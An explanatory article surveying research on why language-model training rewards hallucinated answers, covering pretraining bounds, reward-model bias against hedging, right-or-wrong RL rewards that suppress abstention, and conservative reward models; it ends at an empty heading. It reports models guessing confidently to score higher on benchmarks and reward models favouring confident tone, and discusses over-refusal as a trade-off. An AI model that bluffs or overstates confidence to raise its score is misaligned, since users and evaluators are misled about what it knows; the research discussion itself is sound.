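# Conservative Rewards and Refusal Training Against Hallucination in Language Models

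## Why does ordinary training reward made-up answers?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, each time picking among the continuations that its training has made probable. Its answers to factual questions are fluent whether or not the training text contained the answer. Researchers call a plausible statement of fact that is false or made up a hallucination. Developers can reduce hallucinations in several ways, such as letting the model search the web or changing training so that it no longer rewards invented answers. There are now several designs for doing the latter, but they also lead models to refuse some questions and give fewer correct answers.

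Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly from OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

For DeepSeek-V3 this looks like an unfamiliar question, meaning one whose answer needs knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. The better reply would have been an abstention: an answer that says the model does not know, or is not sure enough to answer. Declining has its own way of going wrong. A model that declines a question it could have answered correctly commits an over-refusal, and a model that declines everything never hallucinates and is no use to anyone. (Chatbots also turn down harmless requests on safety grounds, which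 is a separate problem.)

### One question through four stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each word that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Einstein's birthday appears in that text many times, but Kalai's may appear once or never. For Kalai's birthday, the model learns the form of the answer, a day and a month, and spreads the probability over many dates.

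Kalai and colleagues prove that a certain amount of error follows from this objective even if the training text contains no false sentence. Their proof uses an imaginary sorting task. Half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors drawn at random. The sorter accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

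error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's output lands above the threshold with how often the training text does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

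To apply the bound to the birthday example, suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and cannot decline to answer. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of its items, while δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, slightly below the model's actual error rate of 364/365. For a whole class of arbitrary facts, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of all birthdays.

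The second stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. This teaches the model the format of a conversation, such as answering a question about a birthday with a date. The person who writes the date cannot tell whether the pretrained model had stored it, and examples full of unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make things up.

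Next the developer builds a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is. Raters see two answers to the same question, say "15 June" and "I don't know", and pick one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the standard recipe. It takes the fine-tuned language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number R, and minimises

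−log σ(R(question, chosen answer) − R(question, rejected answer))

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead of the other. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A rater who does not look up the date has only the look of the two answers to go by, and that is what the reward model learns to score.

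In the fourth stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well. When the scores come from a reward model trained on people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For maths problems or quiz questions with a known solution, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares the answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

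Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network to estimate what score to expect. It raises the probability of an answer's words if the answer scores above the estimate and lowers it if the answer scores below, with a limit on the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no extra network. Instead, it samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both algorithms judge an answer by how its score compares with the alternatives, so adding ten points to every reward would change nothing.

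Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift from the reward. This is called the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). The penalty for an answer grows with how much more probable the answer has become than it was in the model that reinforcement learning started from. This stops the model from sliding into strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. A model that spread its guesses over the calendar at the start incurs no penalty for continuing to do so, but if it rarely declined to answer, it incurs some penalty for beginning to decline often.

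### Marks for guessing, none for "I don't know"

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model to decline the birthday question, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's scoring methods discourage this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that signals doubt on every such test.

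"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, from the multiple-choice science test GPQA to SWE-bench, which asks for working repairs to software. Nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gives little. In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, with 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

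*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the paper (*Nature*, 2026), adds measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's small model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. Its successor, GPT-5-mini, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini comes first, despite making more than three times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini was told in the prompt that declining would earn nothing, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. So o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

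A second experiment tested a filter on four leading models of late 2025: ask the model twice, and withhold the answer if the two replies disagree. The filter reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. Accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for xAI's Grok 4. When scoring subtracts a point for each error, the filter raises scores instead, with Grok 4 going from 0.02 to 0.21. The models also guessed too much when the prompt stated the penalty for an error. At a stated penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the filter, which is worse than declining every question.

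This argument about incentives shows that a developer who pursues accuracy benefits from letting the model guess, but neither version of the paper tests how much leaderboards shaped any given model. A benchmark score changes a model only when someone uses it to choose among models, or uses the same scoring rule as a training reward.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, treat right-or-wrong grading as only one of four causes of hallucination. The others are flawed data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and limits from the theory of computation that, they argue, make hallucination inevitable. One of their proofs shows that for any list of models a computer could enumerate, someone can define a "true" answer function that every model on the list gets wrong for at least one input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language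 companion to the Kalai paper, denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Much of this dispute is about what counts as a hallucination. In that proof, any output that differs from the defined truth counts, including "I don't know". In another, on whether a given computer program ever stops, the model may only answer yes or no. If models are allowed to decline, the proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, which OpenAI accepts.

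In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as an agent that acts on flawed beliefs about its environment and, by acting, produces data that reinforce those beliefs. In their analysis, the resulting bad behaviour can be stable, and good behaviour occurs only within narrow ranges of reward settings. If they are right, increasing the reward for honesty may work at one setting and do nothing at another. Researchers can test this by training models with altered rewards.

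### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

When a question has no answer key, the reward comes from people's judgements, which depend partly on the answer's tone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an early study of this question, counted hedges ("I think", "perhaps") and emphatic phrases ("I'm certain") in four public datasets of human preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore showed a slight preference against hedging and no particular preference for emphasis. An open reward model trained on these datasets scored hedged answers far below plain ones on questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

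A plain tone doesn't protect the reader either. In the same study, people deciding whether to trust an AI's answers to hard geography questions relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Raters also seem to spot fewer factual errors in more assertive text, according to experiments by Hosking and colleagues cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

Newer reward models still tend to penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking, on questions in general knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and left others plain. A sound reward model would rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one and the plain wrong one. Hedging the correct answer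 reduced how often the models scored it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The top-ranked model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on arithmetic questions and 46.3% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. When both answers to an MMLU question were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 2.4% of cases.

One of the five reward models, from the Allen Institute for AI, was an exception, preferring the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on a set of trivia questions. The bias also seems separable from the models' judgement of quality. When Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in the reward models' internal activations that tracks hedging, the average penalty on hedged correct answers nearly disappeared, and accuracy on a general test of reward models barely changed.

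Leng and colleagues link the high confidence that chatbots state after RLHF to a bias in the reward model. They made two copies of each answer, identical except for the stated confidence, which was between 7 and 10 on one and between 0 and 3 on the other. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether or not the answer was good. After RLHF, the models' stated confidence clustered at the top of the scale, while the same models had used a wider range before it. In another comparison, the researchers kept the training questions fixed and changed only the reward model, retraining it to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The chatbot trained with this reward model was better calibrated than the one trained with the unmodified version.

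All of this evidence concerns answers that include a hedge or a number. None of the experiments compares the scores for a bare "I don't know" and an invented date. But a reward model that heavily penalizes "I'm not entirely sure, but" would probably not score a reply with no answer highly.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to the habit of declining

The most direct evidence comes from training runs that use the right-or-wrong rule itself as the reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used PPO to train four small open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 and any other response earned 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

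On a set of word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before this training and 8% after it. The other models' refusal rates also fell, most of them to about 1% or less. None of the models had declined very often before the training.

Training makes a model decline less often, even though declining scores no worse than an error, because the algorithms compare each answer's reward with an average or expected reward. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to one question, of which one is correct, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". If the correct answer scores 1 and the others score 0, the average reward is 1/8. The correct answer is 7/8 above the average, so it becomes more likely, while the abstention and the errors are 1/8 below it and become less likely. If all eight score 0, nothing changes. Declining therefore never becomes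 more likely, and it becomes less likely each time a guess is correct. PPO has the same effect because it compares rewards with an estimate of the expected score.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ordinary problems in one of five ways: delete a key fact, make a key fact vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. A hand check of a sample judged 86.93% of the rewrites sound, so some of the reward still went to declining problems that had a solution or that the rewriting had obviously broken. The table compares results after training with no unanswerable problems and with 10% unanswerable problems.

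| Model | Declined, unanswerable maths | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Correct, 2023 American Mathematics Competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
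| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

For three of the four models, a tenth of the data was enough to make the models decline to answer again, and far more often than they had at the start. The smallest model hardly changed until the share reached 30%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, though the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, a set of only 40 problems. At a share of 50%, average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama.

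Song and colleagues interpret the jump on factual questions, which were absent from the training, as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the study's design can't show this. The factual test consists of questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and every answerable question in the study is a maths problem. A model that had only learned to decline whatever did not look like solvable maths would get the same scores. A test that could distinguish these explanations would need to include factual questions that have answers, some known to the model and some not, and count over-refusals.

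### Two ways to change the score

A developer who wants "I don't know" to score higher than an invented birthday can raise the score for admitting ignorance or lower the score for doubtful answers. A conservative reward model does the latter. It is trained not to overrate answers about facts it has not learned, so it would no longer give "15 June" full marks just for looking like a birthday. Related designs subtract points when the reward model is uncertain, or check each claim in a long answer against a source.

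The other option is to reward declining more than a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and a developer-chosen penalty for a wrong answer. The size of the penalty determines how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than declining. With a penalty of zero, this is ordinary right-or-wrong training, in which the model always answers. The unanswerable maths problems are also used to reward declining, but this works only where someone has made sure beforehand that no answer exists. Kalai's birthday does have an answer, and whether a model should give it or decline depends on what that model has learned, so the question can't be labelled in advance for every model.

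## What does a fine-tuned model do with a question it knows nothing about?

Pretraining leaves a model with many plausible dates for Kalai's birthday and no means of choosing among them. The model's response depends partly on its fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose that a model falls back on the response that worked best for the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. It would then give a specific answer if those questions came with specific answers, and decline if they came with "I don't know".

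### The blind guess

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain Einstein's birthday and those of a hundred obscure people. The pretrained model already links Einstein's name to his date, so fine-tuning only has to bring out the link. For the obscure people there is no link, and learning each date from scratch is slow. The model can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions look like in general. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

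P_unf(y) = the P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples (xᵢ, sᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, sᵢ is its training signal (a target answer or a reward function), and L is the loss. The question does not appear inside L, so the same distribution of responses must be used for every unfamiliar question. The hypothesis is that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and defaults to it when later given an unfamiliar question.

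In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target answer. Average loss is lowest when the probability of each answer matches how often it is the target. If the target is B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, a model that gives each 50% without knowing which is correct has an average loss of log 2, about 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A to D would double that loss.

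Kang and colleagues score how unfamiliar a question is by showing the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question, then grading the result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct letter, and they count a question as unfamiliar if it scores above 0.36. On TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, they sample 12 answers and count the question as unfamiliar if more than six are wrong. These cut-offs are loose. A score of 0.36 corresponds to a probability of about 70%, so the unfamiliar group can include questions that the pretrained model would usually get right.

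### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

Most of the experiments use Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. In each comparison, the researchers changed only the training signal on the unfamiliar examples.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on MMLU. The first model's target letters were spread evenly over A to D for familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. The second model's targets had the same even spread for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the second's moved towards half B and half C. The drift appeared even among questions whose correct answer was A or D.

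The TriviaQA experiment compared three ways of labelling the training questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions declined more often instead. The third dataset had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and the resulting model's behaviour did not vary with familiarity. So it matters which questions get the label, and adding refusals at random would teach a model to decline questions it can answer. The result also implies that the pretrained model has some usable signal of what it knows, because otherwise it could not have learned to apply the label selectively.

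### Two rewards, two blind guesses

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO under two rewards. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but declining earned −3 under one and 0 under the other. On a question with four options, a random guess earns on average

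0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

Guessing on an unfamiliar question scores between −3 and 0 on average, so the models increasingly guessed on such questions when declining scored −3 and increasingly declined when it scored 0.

The same arithmetic applies to questions the model partly knows. An answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 on average. If declining earns −3, answering is never worse. If declining earns 0, answering earns more on average than declining only when p is above 60%, so a model that is right half the time should also decline. TriviaQA has no options to pick from, so a wild guess earns barely more than declining when declining earns −3, but the models still learned to guess.

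The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning probably helped. Kang and colleagues had trained the models to decline to answer half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. PPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and these models already abstained often.

Reward models also fall back on a default guess when a question is unfamiliar. The researchers trained some to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, using familiar examples that were half correct and half false. Predictions for unfamiliar test questions drifted towards 1, even for false answers, when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and towards 0 when they were all false. Real rating data would rarely be so lopsided, but the experiment shows that a developer can choose the direction in which a reward model errs, which is the idea behind conservative reward models.

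### How far the hypothesis reaches

The direct tests cover two small models from 2023. One is Mistral 7B, on which the published version of the paper repeats the TriviaQA experiments with supervised and reinforcement learning. The tests also cover only entirely unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues say that their account explains behaviour on these questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar. The curves change gradually as questions become less familiar, but the formula does not predict how.

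The blind guess must also depend partly on the question. A model that knows nothing about a person will answer "When was she born?" with a date and "What was her job?" with an occupation. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word of the question counts towards the answer. They analyse a single-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. Fine-tuning on poorly stored facts shifts its attention from the name to the words that mark the type of question, and the output becomes a generic answer such as "actor". The model gets a fact wrong once its attention to the name falls below d/S, where d is a constant and S measures how strongly the name alone points to the right answer. The model can therefore still get well-stored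 facts right after a shift that makes it get weaker ones wrong. Kang and colleagues' clearest experiment could not have revealed this dependence on the type of question, because it used MMLU, where every answer is a letter.

Models do not automatically fall back on the overall frequencies of answers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and tested them on people absent from the data. Early in training, the models' answers matched the overall frequencies. Once the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also gave confident wrong answers about people absent from the data, though with less confidence than for people they had seen. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, whose hypothesis concerns fine-tuning data that include unfamiliar examples, but it suggests that the calibrated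 guess depends on having such examples.

A model's size and pretraining also affect what it does with a question it knows nothing about, even before fine-tuning. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete lists of 25 items about people who do not exist, such as the comics of a made-up artist. In the Pythia family of open models, those with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and invented about 15% of their answers. Larger models invented over 30%, and no model declined. On real topics, longer pretraining and instruction tuning also generally moved models from repetition towards invention. The prompts presuppose that an answer exists, which discourages declining, but models kept inventing items even after being shown how to abstain.

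### New facts can damage old ones

The suspicion that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up goes back at least to Leo Gao in 2021, and John Schulman also raised it in 2023. In the best-known test, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens to the facts the model already knew, which is a different question from Kang and colleagues'.

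They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tried ten prompts for each question, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four groups, fine-tuned on one group at a time, and measured accuracy on a test set drawn from all four. The table shows accuracy when training stopped at the best moment and after 50 passes through the data.

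| Training group | Pretrained model's answers | Share of all questions | Accuracy, stopped early → trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% → 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% | 39.2% → 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% → 25.8% |

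Training on unknown facts did little harm at first, because the model learned them slowly, but it did more harm later. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. In a linear fit across the mixed datasets, learning the known examples added up to 7.3 points of accuracy, while learning the unknown ones subtracted up to 8.3. The harm extended to kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

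The two middle groups make up 40% of the questions, so the partial familiarity that Kang and colleagues leave open is common. Partly familiar facts are also useful in training. Training on maybe-known facts instead of highly known ones raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered accuracy on highly known ones.

Gekhman and colleagues also relabelled the unknown examples, which made up half of one training set, as "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. Longer training no longer reduced this accuracy. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

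Long answers show a similar pattern. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on human-written reference text with training on a model's own text, filtered to remove claims that the model's internal activations indicate are false. It reports that, for biographies by Mistral 7B, reference text raised the share of supported claims from 29.6% to 54.9%, while the filtered text raised it to 76.6%. The reference text was more accurate, but it contained facts that the model had not stored.

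Newer models still lose known facts in this way. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, but it did not fall when the new facts were left out. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested the same small model and checked its key results on models of up to 32 billion parameters. It found that a few unknown facts do more damage when the model sees no known facts of the same type, for instance when every fact about where a person went to university is about someone unfamiliar to the model. None of these tests used a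 model as large as those that leading companies now offer.

Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to add the new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model was up to 80% accurate on questions similar to its training data but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

### Bad habit or overwritten memory?

Gao and Schulman conjecture that the model picks up a habit of answering without grounds. The rival explanation is that new facts overwrite old ones stored nearby. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such spillover. After a model learned from one fanciful text that joy is associated with the colour vermilion, it also began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. The spillover occurred mainly when the model had given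 the surprising word a probability below one in a thousand before training.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets train the model to state facts it did not know, so if the harm came only from a habit of answering, both should do equal harm. With a million new facts, accuracy on known places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a smaller run, names that mixed the two styles caused a loss in between. The model also forgot more when its internal representations of the new names were closer to those of real cities, as the overwriting explanation predicts. The habit explanation could still account for the gap between names and codes if the model learned to guess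 only about names that look like places.

Researchers agree less about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that attention to the person's name falls as errors rise, which is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' theory. Zucchet and colleagues found attention almost unchanged in their small models and reproduced the forgetting in a network without attention. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model kept 93% accuracy on known facts but learned almost none of the new ones. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge, that accuracy fell to 78%. These results suggest that most of the loss comes from overwriting, though a shift in attention may add to it.

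The proposed repairs build on these findings and protect what the model already knew. Dang and colleagues put known facts at the end of training. When they reserved a fifth of the data for this, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Kaplan and colleagues penalise the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, which cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points while the model learned the new facts almost as well. But every question in both sets of training data has an answer, so a model repaired this way has seen no example of declining to answer, and Kang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that it would go on inventing birthdays.

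## How is a reward model trained to score unfamiliar answers low, and does it help?

Relabelling unfamiliar examples "I don't know" works for short quiz questions, but biographies are harder to relabel because the model usually knows part of the answer. Someone would have to rewrite each one to keep the facts the model knows and drop the rest. Reinforcement learning avoids this rewriting because the model produces its own answers and the developer only has to score them. Kang and colleagues use it for biographies and plot summaries, and score the answers with a conservative reward model, which is trained not to overrate unfamiliar claims.

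### Where the idea comes from

Kang and colleagues cite two sources from April 2023. One is a lecture that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April, available as Berkeley Talks' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to a summary on the technology site The Decoder, Schulman likened a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Fine-tuning a model to give the genre of Star Wars teaches it to output stored knowledge if its graph contains "sci-fi". But if the graph doesn't contain "Solo", fine-tuning the model to name the Han Solo spin-off film teaches it to produce a title without having that knowledge. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers, since ChatGPT has more knowledge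 stored.

Schulman's remedy is to use imitation to teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. This relies on the model having some internal estimate of whether it knows an answer, which he thought was true at least for simple questions.

The other source, Goldberg's (2023) note *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spells out and extends Schulman's argument. It restricts the argument to questions the model must answer from memory, not requests to summarise a supplied text or write a story. Imitation pushes the model towards the correct answer whether or not the model knew it. With a reward, the model has to produce its own answer. A lucky guess may score well, but over many questions made-up answers mostly score badly, so the model learns to rely on what it knows or to decline.

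For this to work, a wrong answer must score lower than declining. Rewards that only separate right from wrong don't ensure that. Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for declining and a strongly negative score for an error, but warns that this is hard to get right. He would start with some supervised examples of "I don't know" so that there is something to reward, but worries that the model will then say it too often.

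One reader objected in the comments that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, showed models hallucinating less after supervised fine-tuning alone than after RLHF. Another replied that this held only for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. The result doesn't refute Goldberg's case for rewards over imitation, because that case assumes a scorer that can tell true from false, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was trained on people's preferences. Schulman said that RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters often lack the information to verify a statement. He also complained that a reward model trained on comparisons predicts which of two answers is better but doesn't give a useful signal of how much better.

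### Overrated and underrated claims

A reward model that starts from a language model also has gaps in its knowledge, so it will score some claims wrongly. Kang and colleagues argue that overrating false claims does more harm than underrating true ones. Their reward adds 2 for each true claim in an answer and subtracts 3 for each false one.

Suppose a biography contains three true claims, worth 6 points in total, and the language model could add an invented birthday. Correct scoring deducts 3 points for the birthday, so the longer version earns 3 and training favours leaving the birthday out. If the reward model scores the birthday as true, the longer version earns 8 and training reinforces it. A reward model that can't distinguish this false date from the real one will probably accept other invented dates too, so the language model learns to invent dates in other answers. Now suppose the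 birthday is true but the reward model scores it as false. The longer version earns 3 instead of 8, and the language model learns to omit the date, which deprives the reader of a fact but doesn't tell them anything false.

Kang and colleagues point to earlier work on offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and overestimated rewards are a common cause of failure. *Chasing the Tail*, a later paper on reward models in general, contains a piece of mathematics that helps to explain why. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) considers an idealised form of training with a KL penalty of strength β. Rank all the answers the model might give by their reward-model score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let q(u) be the true quality of the answers at rank u. After training, the average true quality is

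∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Training weights each rank by the factor e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, an answer at the top counts about 148 times as much as one in the middle. The reward model therefore does a lot of damage if it ranks a false answer at the top, but moving a poor answer from the bottom to elsewhere in the lower half changes almost nothing.

Underrating correct answers can still harm training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares automatic checkers for university-level maths answers. One small checker agreed with human judges on 82.74% of a set of difficult cases, and it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with this checker as the reward lowered its average test score from 13.31 to 9.54. Using a checker with 95.24% agreement instead raised the score to 31.80. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of underrating,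 because the weaker checker also made other mistakes. A maths problem calls for one complete answer, so the model can't drop the doubtful part as it can in a biography. Kang and colleagues' asymmetry probably holds best where a shorter answer is still useful.

### Four steps from one base model

The recipe for a conservative reward model is short:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the task, such as writing biographies. (Showing it a few examples in the prompt can be enough.)
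2. Sample its answers to a large set of prompts.
3. Label those answers for truth.
4. Train a reward model on the labelled answers, starting from the same pretrained model.

The reward model learns to score unfamiliar answers low because it starts from the same pretrained model as the one that writes the answers. No separate step is needed to make it cautious. Suppose the pretrained model never learned Kalai's birthday. The copy that writes biographies makes up a date, and the checker labels it false. The date is also unfamiliar to the copy that becomes the reward model, so that copy is trained to give an unfamiliar claim a low score. After thousands of such examples, it gives unfamiliar claims low scores in general, as the blind-guess hypothesis predicts.

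If the answers instead come from a larger model that has learned the birthday, the checker labels the date true. Training on that label teaches the small reward model to score specific dates high even when they are unfamiliar to it. This is the same problem as Schulman's "Solo" example, but in the reward model.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the unfamiliar claims are true when the small model writes the answers, and 70% when the larger model does. A reward model that can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones does best by predicting the average reward, which is 5 × 0.2 − 3 = −2 points per unfamiliar claim in the first case and 5 × 0.7 − 3 = +0.5 in the second. Leaving a claim out earns 0. The first reward model therefore trains the language model to drop unfamiliar claims. The second trains it to add them, even though the language model in training is the small one and only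 20% of its unfamiliar claims are true.

In this example, the "conservative" reward model is accurate on average about the answers it will score, and it doesn't subtract points for uncertainty. It would stop being accurate if a developer used it to score a model with more knowledge, since many claims unfamiliar to the reward model would then be true. Goldberg describes a similar mismatch in imitation, where a model trained to copy GPT's answers may learn to decline questions that it could have answered but GPT could not.

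### Biographies and plots

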